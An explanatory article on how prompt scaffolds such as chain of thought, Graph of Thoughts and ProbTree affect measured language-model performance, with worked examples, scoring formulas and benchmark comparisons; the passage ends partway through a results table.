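# Prompt scaffolds as elicitation: how splitting, merging and scoring change measured language-model performance

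## What is a prompt scaffold, and what does it mean to elicit a capability?

A prompt scaffold is a program that calls a language model, together with the prompts the program uses. It determines which calls go to the model, what text each call contains and how the outputs combine into a final answer. The model itself stays unchanged. A model that fails a test when asked the question directly may pass when a scaffold splits the question into parts, gathers several attempts or checks the results. Scaffolds are therefore among the main tools for elicitation, which is evaluators' term for getting a trained model to perform as well as it can on a task.

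### A single call

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To continue a text, it computes a probability for each possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) describes reasoning in such a model as this same next-token prediction repeated many times.

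A call is one exchange in which a model receives input text, the prompt, and returns output text, the reply. *Demystifying Chains, Trees, and Graphs of Thoughts* (Besta, Memedi and colleagues, 2024) breaks a call into steps. The provider may first add instructions or retrieved documents to the prompt. The result joins the context, which is all the text available to the model. The model then generates its output from the context, usually with its weights (the numbers set by training) frozen, and the output joins the context too. A new call that starts with an empty context retains nothing from earlier calls, so a scaffold that needs the result of its third call in its seventh has to copy that result into the seventh prompt.

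The context window, the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once, used to be small. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) wrote some of their examples in compact Python notation, partly because models then usually accepted no more than 2,048 tokens.

Sampling temperature controls how random the choice of the next token is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding), so the same prompt gives nearly the same reply each time. At higher temperatures the replies vary, and several scaffolds depend on that variation.

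A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for grading the answers. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the model gets right. GSM8K, a common benchmark in this literature, consists of grade-school mathematics word problems.

### From direct prompting to search

In direct prompting, the simplest use of a model call, the prompt states the problem and the model answers immediately. The prompt may include a few solved examples (few-shot prompting) or none (zero-shot prompting).

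A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that the model writes before its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) elicited it by adding working to each solved example in the prompt. In one test problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the solved example in the prompt gave only an answer, the model answered 27. When the example also showed its working, the model wrote 23 − 20 = 3, then correctly concluded 3 + 6 = 9. Chain-of-thought prompting needs only one model call and hardly any surrounding code, so it is about the smallest technique that counts as a scaffold.

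Self-consistency samples several chains of thought for the same question. A program then discards the reasoning and returns the most common final answer. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) drew 40 samples per question from Google's PaLM-540B at temperature 0.7. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% with one greedy chain to 74.4%. Voting works only when answers can match one another, as numbers or multiple-choice letters can, so the method does not carry over directly to essays.

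Least-to-most prompting explicitly splits the problem. One call asks the model to break it into easier sub-problems, and later calls solve these in order, with the answers so far included in each prompt. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tests, the model had to join the last letters of a list of words. For "think, machine, learning", the scaffold first gets "ke" from the first two words, then asks about the full list with that result in the prompt, so the model only has to add "g".

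*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) turns problem-solving into a search over "thoughts", intermediate units of output that are large enough to judge and small enough to produce in several versions. Its clearest example is the Game of 24, in which the player must reach 24 from four given numbers with basic arithmetic. From 4, 9, 10 and 13, a first thought might be 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. At each of three steps, the model proposes next equations and further calls rate every candidate as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program then continues from the best five, dropping the other branches and never merging any.

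The ReAct loop adds interaction with something outside the model. The model writes a thought, takes an action, reads the result and repeats. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tested a version on factual questions in which the model could search for a Wikipedia page, look up a string on that page, or finish with an answer.

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before answering, even without a worked example in the prompt. Their developers train them to do this, usually by reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outcomes). In *Test-time Scaling of LLMs*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) therefore classify reinforcement learning as a training-time technique, separate from methods that use extra computation on a model whose parameters stay the same. They also note that the chains it produces are often longer than necessary.

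Each row of the table compares methods on the same model. The first two rows come from Zhou and colleagues, the Game of 24 results from Yao and colleagues' *Tree of Thoughts* experiments, and the last two rows from the ReAct paper.

| Task | Model | Direct prompting | Chain of thought | More elaborate method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last letters of 12 words | code-davinci-002 | 0.0% | 31.8% | 74.0% (least-to-most) |
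| SCAN: commands into action sequences longer than the examples | code-davinci-002 | 16.7% | 16.2% | 99.7% (least-to-most) |
| Game of 24 | GPT-4 | 7.3% | 4.0% | 74% (Tree of Thoughts) |
| HotpotQA: questions that need two Wikipedia articles | PaLM-540B | 28.7% | 29.4% | 27.4% (ReAct) |
| FEVER: checking factual claims | PaLM-540B | 57.1% | 56.3% | 60.9% (ReAct) |

The model is the same across each row, but the score on twelve-word lists rises from zero to 74%. The largest jumps are on tasks that divide easily into steps. The Game of 24 figure comes from 100 relatively hard puzzles, ranked by how long people take to solve them. On HotpotQA, ReAct scored slightly below direct prompting even though it could consult Wikipedia. In a sample of its failures that the researchers read, 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful and 47% from faulty reasoning, which included repeating the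 same thought and action in a loop.

Researchers can also easily credit the wrong part of a scaffold. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) tested the parts of ReAct on tasks such as AlfWorld, a text game set in a household. Performance depended on how closely the solved examples in the prompt resembled the new problem, not on the alternation of thoughts and actions or the content of the thoughts.

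### Lineage

Splitting questions is older than prompting. In *Multi-hop Reading Comprehension through Question Decomposition and Rescoring*, Min, Zhong and colleagues (2019) trained a model on 400 annotated examples to split a question into simpler ones, and trained a scorer to choose among different ways of splitting it. In *Unsupervised Question Decomposition for Question Answering*, Perez, Lewis and colleagues (2020) split questions without those annotations and trained another model to merge the sub-answers. Nye and colleagues then had models write intermediate computations on "scratchpads", which the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) places before chain of thought. In 2022, chain-of-thought and least-to-most prompting replaced the specially trained parts with a few examples in the prompt of a general model. Tree of Thoughts followed in May 2023. In August, *Graph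 of Thoughts* (Besta, Blach and colleagues, 2023) allowed separate branches to merge. Much of the work since then has gone into agent scaffolds, which run a loop like ReAct's over long tasks with a command line, files or a browser. People no longer have to write the scaffold themselves. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), a stronger model builds one for a weaker model and refines it against test results.

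The survey by Besta and colleagues classifies most of these methods by shape. Each thought is a node, and an edge runs from one thought to another that depends on it. Chain of thought is then a single path, self-consistency is a set of parallel paths from one starting point, and Tree of Thoughts is a tree. In a general graph, thoughts can also be merged, meaning that one thought has several parents. The shape doesn't determine who designs the split, so Yang and colleagues sort methods by both. A person can fix all the sub-tasks in advance, which is predictable but rigid, or the model can work them out for each question, though it may skip a necessary step or add an irrelevant one. Many systems combine the two approaches.

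### What a score belongs to

With direct prompting, a model adding 48,617,925 and 51,382,075 has to write the answer from left to right. The first digit is difficult because seven of the eight columns add up to 9, so whether the answer starts with a 9 or a 1 depends on a carry from the last column, 5 + 5. The correct answer is 100,000,000, but a model that drops the carry could answer 99,999,990.

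A scaffold can split the addition into one prompt per column, starting from the right, so that the model never has to add more than two digits and a carry in one call. The first prompt is 5 + 5. The program reads the reply, 10, stores the 0 and carries the 1 into the next prompt, which is 2 + 7 + 1. After eight calls, the program joins the stored digits.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gets 40% of a hundred such sums right in the first set-up and 98% in the second. Both scores reflect the set-up as well as the model's ability to add. The second set-up took eight times as many calls and relied on a procedure for carrying that a person wrote. A strong current model would probably succeed with the single call anyway, and the scaffold would only add expense. A score therefore depends on the model, scaffold, compute budget and task together, and can be written as S(m, s, b, t), where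 b is the number of tokens or calls, or the amount of money, that the system may use.

A scaffold in the narrow sense only arranges calls to the model as it is, unlike two other ways of raising a score. In the same example, fine-tuning would train the model further on thousands of sums, changing its weights and so making it a different model. Tool access would let the model hand the sum to a Python interpreter, which would do the arithmetic outside the model.

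Real systems usually mix all three. The ReAct paper combines a prompt format with a Wikipedia tool, and also reports results for smaller models fine-tuned on 3,000 successful runs. METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, tried to separate the contributions on 195 tasks for agents. With the same simple scaffold, the success rate was 5% for the raw GPT-4 and 30% for the version that OpenAI had trained further and released in June 2023. With METR's own improvements, that version reached 38%. The eight-point gain was not statistically significant and did not come from scaffolding alone, since METR had added new prompts, more tools and a separately trained model that chose among eight candidate actions at every step.

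Current coding benchmarks have the same difficulty. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which uses "harness" and "scaffold" interchangeably, compares three scaffolds. One gives the model only a command line and kills any command after 30 seconds, while the other two add tools for reading, searching and editing files and set no such limit. In *ANCHOR* (2026), another coding benchmark, GPT-5.4-Mini scores 58.5% on one measure under a scaffold called OpenCode and 30.8% under one called Cline. The comparison covers prompts, tools and workflow together, so it cannot show which of them made the difference.

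Leaving s out of a report can hide differences between models as well as inflate scores. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a set-up in which the harness performs every critical step and the model only fills in templates. Average scores are highest in this set-up, and the models tie. Their scores spread out when each model has to do the whole job itself.

### Elicitation and the elicitation gap

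The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, treats elicitation as unlocking abilities already latent in a trained model. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual techniques: prompts that encourage planning or decomposition, access to tools, choosing the best of several replies, agent scaffolds, and groups of model instances that criticise one another. Elicitation is therefore broader than scaffolding. Guidance from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, covers elicitation experiments under evaluation design, which comes before writing the evaluation code.

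The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a model got on a test and the score it could reach with better prompting, tools, scaffolding or tuning. If the invented test of addition had stopped at the single call, the gap would have been at least 58 points. Nobody can try every possible scaffold, so finding a better one gives only a minimum for the gap, and failing to find one does not show that the gap is zero. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI models, concludes that a claim about a capability describes only a testing configuration if it omits how the researchers elicited that capability.

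The column-by-column scaffold supplied the method of carrying, so it may have provided an ability to add long numbers rather than drawn out a "latent" one. METR (2024), in guidelines that accompany its experiments, offers a rough way to tell the difference. A failure is "spurious", and the evaluator should fix it, if one piece of general advice included in the prompt for every task would remove it. A failure is "real" if the model lacks a hint specific to one task. The evaluator may try to remove a real failure while developing the scaffold on practice tasks, but should leave it if it appears in the final test. METR calls these recommendations informed guesses and had not tested whether the categories are valid. By METR's standard, a reminder to check the answer is fair elicitation for any sum, while a recipe for carrying digits, written for this one kind of problem, looks more like help.

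## How does Graph of Thoughts split, merge and score a task?

Tree of Thoughts keeps only the best partial solutions, which suits a puzzle with many routes to one answer. A scaffold that splits a list in half must keep both halves and recombine them, so Graph of Thoughts adds a step that merges several outputs into one. Besta and colleagues demonstrated it mainly by sorting lists of digits with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model they chose for budget reasons. The models they considered could not reliably sort such lists beyond a certain length, because they lost or added copies of repeated digits.

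### A list of eight digits

Take the list [5, 1, 5, 0, 3, 3, 9, 1]. One call splits it into [5, 1, 5, 0] and [3, 3, 9, 1]. The scaffold then asks the model several times to sort the first half. Suppose that two of the replies are [0, 1, 5, 5] and [0, 1, 5]. A scorer, in this case a few lines of ordinary code, rates each reply with a measure called the error-scope:

error-scope = X + Y

X = Σ (i = 1 to m − 1) sgn(max(bᵢ − bᵢ₊₁, 0))

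Y = Σ (d = 0 to 9) | copies of d in the output − copies of d in the input |

The output is the sequence b₁ to bₘ. The function sgn gives 1 for a positive number and 0 for zero, so X is the number of neighbouring pairs in the wrong order. Y is the number of missing or surplus digits. Both replies are in ascending order, so X is 0 for each. The reply [0, 1, 5, 5] contains exactly the digits of the input, so Y and the error-scope are both 0. The reply [0, 1, 5] has one 5 where the input has two, so its error-scope is 1.

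The program keeps [0, 1, 5, 5]. It processes the second half the same way and gets [1, 3, 3, 9]. Another call merges the two halves into [0, 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, 9].

An error-scope of zero guarantees a correct answer, because a list in ascending order with the same digits as the input must be the sorted input. The scorer can check this against the input alone. Few tasks outside mathematics and programming have such a good checker.

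### Thoughts, operations and scores

Besta and colleagues define Graph of Thoughts as a tuple (G, T, E, R). G is the graph of all thoughts so far, T is the set of transformations that can change the graph, E is the evaluator that scores a thought, and R is the ranking function that selects the best thoughts.

The graph consists of a set V of thoughts connected by edges. An edge means that the scaffold explicitly instructed the model to use one thought in producing another. Thoughts can be of different kinds, so in a writing task some might be plans and others finished paragraphs.

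A transformation adds a set of new thoughts, V⁺, and may delete a set of old ones, V⁻, so that the new set of thoughts is V′ = (V ∪ V⁺) \ V⁻. The edges change in the same way. Deleting thoughts saves space in the context when a line of reasoning looks unpromising. The three main transformations differ in what they add:

| Operation | New thoughts | New edges | In the sorting example |
|---|---|---|---|
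| Generate | v₁ to vₖ | from one existing thought to each new one | k attempts at sorting a half |
| Aggregate | one, v⁺ | from each of the merged thoughts to v⁺ | one list from two sorted halves |
| Refine | none | a loop from a thought to itself | a corrected version of a faulty list |

Graph of Thoughts scores thoughts and keeps the best ones in separate operations. The evaluator E(v, G, p) scores a thought v. It can use the whole graph G because a score may be relative to other thoughts, and the language model p because some tasks have no simple checker. A person can also supply the score. The ranking function R(G, p, h) returns the h highest-scoring thoughts, and h is 1 in the sorting plan.

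### A plan written in advance

A person sets the order of these operations before the run in a plan called the Graph of Operations, which doesn't change afterwards. During the run, the program keeps a separate record, called the Graph Reasoning State, of the operations it has finished and of every thought with its score and validity.

The plan for 32 digits has four steps:

1. Split the list into two lists of 16.
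2. Sort each of these five times, score the attempts and keep the best.
3. Merge the two sorted lists ten times, score the attempts and keep the best.
4. Ask the model ten times to repair any mistakes in the merged list, score the attempts and keep the best.

The Controller module carries out the plan. For each operation, the Prompter fills in a prompt template, the model replies, the Parser extracts the list from the reply and the Scoring module rates it. In Besta and colleagues' released code, the user adds operations to the plan one at a time and gives the Score operation a function that counts errors. A separate operation, GroundTruth, tests the answer.

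### Why merging needs a graph

A merged list has two parents, one for each half, but a node in a tree can have only one. A chain could avoid this problem by sorting the first half, then sorting the second half with the first result still in the prompt, and then merging the two. It would reach the same answer, but the steps would have to run one after another.

Besta and colleagues express this trade-off with two quantities. Latency is the number of steps from the start to the final thought. Volume is the number of earlier thoughts from which a path leads to the final thought, and which could therefore have influenced it. For a scaffold that produces about N thoughts, with branching factor k, they give these values:

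| Scaffold | Assumed shape | Latency | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | one chain | N | N |
| Self-consistency | k separate chains from one start | N/k | N/k |
| Tree of Thoughts | complete tree, k branches at each thought | logₖ N | O(logₖ N) |
| Graph of Thoughts | the same tree joined at its leaves to its mirror image | logₖ N | N |

Suppose a scaffold halves a task three times, into eight pieces, and then merges the results in pairs until one remains, producing 22 thoughts in all. The final thought is six steps from the start and has 21 predecessors, meaning thoughts with a path to it. The last thought in a chain of 22 also has 21 predecessors, but it is 21 steps from the start. Without the merging steps, each of the eight end points is three steps from the start but has only three predecessors.

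The table counts every thought as taking the same time to produce, although a merged list is longer than the lists that went into it. The low latency also depends on software that runs independent calls at the same time. Fricke, Malberg and Groh (2026), in *Framework of Thoughts*, rebuilt both scaffolds for lists of 128 numbers. Running calls in parallel instead of one after another cut the time per list from 259 to 30 seconds for Graph of Thoughts and from 452 to 39 seconds for Tree of Thoughts.

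Volume is harder to interpret because it counts thoughts that could have contributed to the answer, whether or not they improved it. When the volume is large, earlier thoughts can pass on errors as well as useful results.

### The four tasks and their results

Besta and colleagues wrote plans for four tasks:

| Task | What the plan splits | What it merges | What the scorer measures |
|---|---|---|---|
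| Sorting 32, 64 or 128 digits | the list | sorted sublists | wrong order, missing and surplus digits |
| Intersecting two sets of 32, 64 or 128 numbers | the second set | the elements that each part shares with the first set | difference from the true intersection |
| Counting how often a text names each country | the text, into passages | counts for each passage | difference from the correct counts |
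| Merging four non-disclosure agreements | nothing | several complete drafts | the model's own ratings |

In document merging, unlike the other tasks, the scaffold never divides the input. In the main version, each draft covers all four agreements, and aggregation combines the best drafts into a new one. Merging can therefore mean either assembling different parts of an answer or combining alternative versions of the whole answer.

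The experiments used a temperature of 1 and 100 inputs per task, except for document merging, which had 50. Besta and colleagues also tried Llama-2, an open model from Meta, but it usually did worse than GPT-3.5 and ran too slowly for them to collect enough samples.

The Graph of Thoughts paper compares its method with direct prompting, chain of thought and two versions of Tree of Thoughts. One tree tried more alternatives at each level. The other tried fewer but had more levels, and it usually cost much less. For lists of 128 digits, Graph of Thoughts had a median error about 62% lower than the broader tree's and cost over 31% less. Its median error was about 69% lower than the deeper tree's.

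At 64 digits, Graph of Thoughts had a median error about 61% below the cheaper tree, 65% below chain of thought and 83% below direct prompting. At 32 digits, its improvement over the cheaper tree was negligible. The benefit grew with list length, as expected if the difficulty lay in handling many digits in one call. Graph of Thoughts also outperformed all these baselines on the other three tasks.

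The percentages refer to the number of mistakes in a list, so a 62% reduction doesn't mean that 62% more lists came out right. In the rerun by Fricke and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo averaged 12.7 mistakes per list with Graph of Thoughts and 18.4 with Tree of Thoughts on 50 test lists of 128 numbers. Typical outputs were still far from correct with either scaffold.

In that rerun, Graph of Thoughts made 31% fewer mistakes, half the original headline reduction, although the rerun compares means and the original compares medians. The cost saving was larger, with Graph of Thoughts at 5.0 cents per list and Tree of Thoughts at 15.9. Fricke and colleagues then searched for better settings for both scaffolds without letting either cost more than before. The averages barely changed, to 12.1 mistakes for Graph of Thoughts and 18.2 for Tree of Thoughts, so poor tuning of Tree of Thoughts is unlikely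 to be the only reason for the original advantage.

In Fricke and colleagues' version, the tree scaffold never splits the list. It has the model sort the whole list several times, keeps the attempt with the fewest mistakes and then has the model repair the whole list. Both scaffolds can use the error count to choose among attempts, so the difference between them comes mainly from splitting and merging. The comparison is good evidence that GPT-3.5 did better with 16 digits at a time than with repeated repairs to all 128, but it is weaker evidence about trees and graphs in general, because only the graph scaffold was set up to split the task.

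The comparison with direct prompting and chain of thought is less informative, since both cost far less. Besta and colleagues acknowledge this, and write that making multiple attempts at each step is one reason their scaffold did better. A useful control would have been to ask the model for the whole sorted list many times, at the same total cost, and keep the attempt with the lowest error-scope. This would have separated the benefit of splitting the task from the benefit of making more attempts.

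Self-consistency, which Graph of Thoughts describes as returning the best of several chains according to some score, comes close to that control. The paper includes it in the table of latency and volume but omits it from the reported results, saying it added no relevant insight. The first level of the tree scaffold does something similar, but the paper gives no separate figure for it.

Splitting also uses extra tokens, because every call repeats the instructions and solved examples, even though inputs and replies shrink with the size of the pieces. In keyword counting, this overhead became significant when the number of passages rose from four to eight, and shorter examples reduced it.

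### Inside one sorting run

The appendix to the paper includes a complete run on 32 digits, with every reply. One run cannot give reliable success rates, but it does show how much each operation contributed:

| Step | Replies | Fully correct replies | Errors in the reply that went forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the list | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sort the first 16 digits | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Sort the second 16 digits | 5 | 1 | 0 |
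| Merge the two halves | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Repair the merged list | 10 | 1 | 0 |

Besta and colleagues advise splitting a task until the model can solve each piece correctly most of the time with a single prompt. In this run, the model sorted each half correctly once in five attempts. They also write that combining partial results is usually easier than solving a large problem from scratch, but all ten merges in this run contained mistakes.

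The repair step was even less reliable. The starting list was missing only one number, a 1, and eight of the ten attempted repairs made it worse, in one case producing ten errors. In the only successful repair, the model wrongly wrote that eleven digits were missing before producing the correct list.

The run succeeded because the scorer picked out the one correct reply among the five for each half. A majority vote would have failed, because the four wrong replies for each half were identical. If an attempt succeeds one time in five, five attempts include at least one success with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, and a perfect checker will find it.

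The run also shows how far a real plan can depart from the table of latency and volume. The model gave 31 replies, but only four fed into the final list: the split, one sorted version of each half and one merged list. The rest were rejected attempts.

Merging was much easier in set intersection. The plan divides the second set into separate parts, so the model only has to append one short list of shared elements to another, rather than interleave two lists in order while keeping count of repeated digits. In the example run, all ten attempts at this merge were correct.

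### Scorers that contain the answer

The error-scope for sorting needs only the input and the output. For set intersection, Besta and colleagues use a different formula. If A and B are the two input sets and C is the model's output, then

error-scope = |C \ (A ∩ B)| + |(A ∩ B) \ C| + X_d

The first term counts elements that do not belong in the output, the second counts missing elements, and X_d counts duplicates. Because the formula includes the correct answer, A ∩ B, a program has to compute that answer before it can score the model's attempt.

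Keyword counting raises the same difficulty. To score an attempt, the program adds up the absolute differences between the model's count and the correct count for each country. The plan calls for ten counts of every passage, scores each one and sends only the best forward. The scaffold therefore uses the correct counts while it is still running, whereas ordinary grading would happen only after it had finished.

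The example run suggests that the correct counts influenced which replies survived. For the first passage, six of the ten replies gave the same answer, which had three errors, but the scaffold passed on a less common answer with one error. For the second passage, seven replies agreed on an answer with four errors, but the only reply with as few as one error went into the merge.

The final result had two errors, whereas majority votes on the passages, followed by correct merging, would have given seven. A scorer without access to the correct counts would have had little reason to prefer that one reply for the second passage. This is an inference from the paper's definition and one example run, but the set-intersection run fits the same pattern, since the scaffold selected the only correct reply of the five for the second part.

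A scaffold that uses the answer key to choose among ten attempts measures whether the model can produce at least one correct answer. It doesn't measure whether the model, or a user without the key, could tell which answer was correct. The result reflects a real property of the model, but that property differs from the accuracy of a single submitted answer.

A short program can sort digits, intersect sets or search a text for country names. For three of the four tasks, anyone who can build the scorer could therefore solve the problem without a language model. These tasks are useful in research because their errors are easy to count and their difficulty is easy to adjust, but they provide less evidence about work that has no exact checker.

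In the document-merging task, the model rates each merged agreement from 0 to 10 for how little it repeats itself and how much of the original information it retains. The scaffold collects each rating three times, averages the replies and takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. With averages of 6 and 9, the score would be 2 × 6 × 9 / (6 + 9) = 7.2. The harmonic mean prevents a draft from scoring well if it keeps all the information but repeats most of it.

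But the scaffold selects drafts using the same ratings that serve as the reported result. If the model overrates a certain kind of draft, the scaffold will tend to select that kind, and the reported score will then be high. Ratings from independent readers, or at least from a different model, would have been a better final test.

### Who supplied the decomposition?

A person wrote the plan, which fixed the number of pieces, the number of attempts, the order of the merges and the use of a repair step. The prompts also contained much of the method. The merging prompt gave the steps of merge sort, a standard sorting algorithm: compare the first elements of the two lists, move the smaller one to the output, repeat until one list is empty, then append the rest of the other.

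The repair prompt is even more specific. It tells the model to compare how many times each digit appears in the two lists and to add or remove digits until the counts match. Besta and colleagues had already identified missing and extra digits as the mistake the models made when sorting, so the model was correcting a failure that people had diagnosed for it.

By METR's rough standard, these instructions are closer to a hint for one task than to general advice, as is the procedure for carrying digits in long addition. GPT-3.5 carried out short steps of a known algorithm, often badly, while a program supervised it. The experiment did not test whether the model could find the algorithm itself or decide that the list needed splitting.

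An evaluator should count the plan when measuring what a skilled user could achieve with GPT-3.5, but not when measuring what the model can do by itself. A skilled user could write such a plan, and would have to write it only once for each kind of task, because the same plan works for every list of the same length.

Fricke and colleagues sort fifteen prompting methods by how much of the structure a person has to provide. Graph of Thoughts is the only one they class as fully manual, while Tree of Thoughts and chain of thought are classed as semi-automatic. In their later survey, Besta and colleagues acknowledge that scaffolds of this general kind have high inference costs, are hard to design and maintain, and are restricted to simple tasks such as the Game of 24.

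### Later versions

Later researchers have tried to remove the handwritten parts. Shin and Kim (2025), in *Enhancing Graph of Thought*, start from a basic prompt and let the scaffold develop the answer. One node answers, and another asks the model to evaluate the answer and explain its rating. The scorer uses the probabilities the model assigns to possible scores, so it can reflect the model's uncertainty as well as the score the model writes. This replaces the exact checker with the model's judgement, which is more widely available but can be wrong.

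*ARIES* (Gimenes, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses one model to choose the operations and another to carry them out. The first model reads a text description of the current graph, including the actions so far, and chooses whether to split, solve, refine, merge or discard. Because its choices vary from call to call, the scaffold samples several and takes the most common one.

Their main test was HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems with automatic tests, which they ran on Meta's Llama-3.1-405B. They also built fixed plans in the style of Graph of Thoughts and tuned these by automated search. This gives a rare comparison between such a plan and direct prompting on a task that people care about more than sorting digits:

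| Method on HumanEval | Accuracy | Average model queries per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 77.4% | 1 |
| Fixed Graph of Thoughts plan, after 25% of the search for settings | 66.3% | 34.8 |

The fixed plan used about 35 times as many queries and scored 11 points lower. Finding its settings had already taken 1,160 queries, and halfway through that search its accuracy was still only 67.5%. One possible reason is that functions in a program have to fit together, whereas two halves of a list can be sorted independently.

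Gimenes and colleagues report that letting the model choose the operations gave up to 29% higher accuracy on HumanEval than the fixed plans, with 35% lower inference cost and no search for settings. Smaller models and deeper decompositions still caused failures, so letting the model choose did not make splitting reliable in general.

These figures all come from older models. Fricke and colleagues kept GPT-3.5-Turbo for sorting so that they could compare their results with the original ones, and Llama-3.1 is also well behind the models of late 2026. A strong current model would probably sort 128 digits in one call, or write a program to do it if it had a Python interpreter. The 62% reduction is best read as a result about GPT-3.5 in 2023, on a task that a person had already worked out how to divide.

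## How do question-decomposition trees build an answer?

Graph of Thoughts relies on a person to write a plan in advance and, for most of its tasks, on a program that can check the result. Neither is available for a question such as "When did the religious order that founded Harvard College reach the part of the United States covered by a newspaper called the *Rainbow Times*?" Each such question needs its own split, and no short program can check the date. In a question-decomposition tree, the model therefore splits the question itself, and the score is often the probability that the model assigns to its own words.

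Researchers call these questions multi-hop, because the answer to one step supplies the subject of the next. The original question is the root of the tree, every other node is a sub-question of its parent, and a leaf is a question that needs no further splitting. The scaffold starts with the leaves and answers a parent only after its children:

| Order | Question | Place in the tree | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
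| 1 | Who founded Harvard College? | leaf under question 3 | Massachusetts General Court |
| 2 | Which religious order was #1 part of? | leaf under question 3 | Puritan |
| 3 | Which religious order founded Harvard College? | child of the root | Puritan |
| 4 | Which region does the *Rainbow Times* serve? | leaf under the root | New England |
| 5 | When did #1 arrive in #2? | leaf under the root | 1630 |
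| 6 | The original question | root | 1630 |

The placeholder "#1" stands for the answer to the first sub-question under the same parent. In question 2 it is the Massachusetts General Court, and in question 5 it is the Puritans. The program fills in these names before it runs a search, because a search without them can miss relevant text (*Don't Lose Entities from Retrieval to Generation*, 2026). A question that compares two named people doesn't have this problem, because all its sub-questions can be written at once.

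Unlike the branches in Tree of Thoughts, these are not rivals, and the scaffold needs the answers from all of them.

### Rival splits in 2019 and 2020

Min and colleagues trained a scorer to choose between leaving a question whole and splitting it in one of three ways. A reading model answered every version first, so the scorer could use each answer and its supporting paragraph to choose.

They measured the results in F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the system's words that are in the correct answer) and recall (the share of the correct answer's words that the system gave). If the correct answer is "Louis X of France", the reply "Louis X" has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67.

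On HotpotQA, the trained scorer reached 70.6 F1, compared with 63.6 for choosing the type of split before answering and 61.7 for using the reading model's own confidence. Always choosing the best version would have reached 76.8. The reading model had never been trained on multi-hop questions, which may partly explain why its confidence was so unreliable.

Perez and colleagues found that sub-questions helped by supplying evidence. Their baseline scored 77.0 F1 on HotpotQA. Adding only the sub-questions gave 76.9, while adding only the sentences that contained the sub-answers gave 80.2. The choice of decomposition mattered little. When they replaced the most probable decomposition with one ranked as low as fifth, the score never fell below 79.3.

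### ProbTree's two phases

In *Probabilistic Tree-of-thought Reasoning for Answering Knowledge-intensive Complex Questions*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) replaced the trained parts with prompts to one general model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Their scaffold, ProbTree, has an understanding phase and a reasoning phase.

In the first phase, the model writes the whole tree, with at most three children under each node. For one of the datasets, the prompt included 20 example questions with trees written by people, but the model had to split each new question itself.

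The program also records how probable the model found its own split. If the text of a node's sub-questions consists of the tokens x₁ to xₘ, the decomposition score is their average log-likelihood:

ds = (1/m) Σ (j = 1 to m) log p(xⱼ | all earlier text)

The logarithm of 1 is 0, so scores are negative, and a score closer to zero means higher confidence.

In the second phase, the model can answer a node in three ways:

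- **From child answers:** the prompt contains the sub-questions and the answers chosen for them.
- **From retrieved text:** the prompt contains paragraphs that a search found for this question and for the questions below it.
- **From memory:** the prompt contains no supporting text.

A leaf has no children, so only the last two apply. Each time, the model writes a short explanation and then an answer. The confidence of an answer from text or memory is the average log-likelihood of the explanation, by the same kind of formula as above. An answer from n children also depends on the split and on the earlier answers, so its score averages everything together:

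s = (ds + s₁ + … + sₙ + e) / (n + 2)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the children's confidence scores and e is the average log-likelihood of the new explanation. The scaffold keeps the answer with the highest score of the three.

### One node worked through

Take the root of the Harvard tree, with invented log-likelihoods. The decomposition score is −0.10. The three children score −0.05 for "Puritan", −0.08 for "New England" and −0.12 for "1630". The model combines them into an explanation that scores −0.05 and ends in "1630". Then

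s = (−0.10 − 0.05 − 0.08 − 0.12 − 0.05) / 5 = −0.40 / 5 = −0.08

Suppose the retrieved text gives "1620" with a score of −0.10, and memory gives the same year with a score of −0.20. The scaffold keeps "1630". If the third child had scored −0.32 instead of −0.12, the average would have been −0.12, and the scaffold would have chosen the retrieved text's answer, "1620".

A single wrong sub-answer can make the final answer wrong, but it counts as only one term in five. ProbTree partly guards against this by giving the model the original question again at the parent. In one of Cao and colleagues' examples, the question is which Canadian band released "Counterparts" and had a drummer in a hall of fame. The last sub-question was wrongly about the drummer, so a scaffold that returned the last sub-answer gave "Neil Peart", whereas ProbTree returned to the original question and gave "Rush".

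The confidence rule is also used to choose between answers from memory and answers from retrieved text. When asked who founded Harvard College, the model answered "John Harvard" based on a misleading passage, but it was more confident in the correct answer from memory. When asked when the Puritans arrived, it answered 1620 from memory but was more confident in 1630, the answer it got from the retrieved text.

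### How much came from the tree?

Cao and colleagues tested ProbTree on 500 questions from each of three datasets. Besides HotpotQA, they used MuSiQue, whose questions take two to four steps, and 2WikiMultiHopQA, which people generated from templates. Two of the baselines also work in steps. IRCoT runs a search after each sentence of its chain of thought, and Self-Ask has the model pose one follow-up question at a time and searches for each. The scores are F1:

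| Method | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 39.5 | 16.9 | 33.6 |
| Chain of thought | 46.7 | 23.1 | 39.4 |
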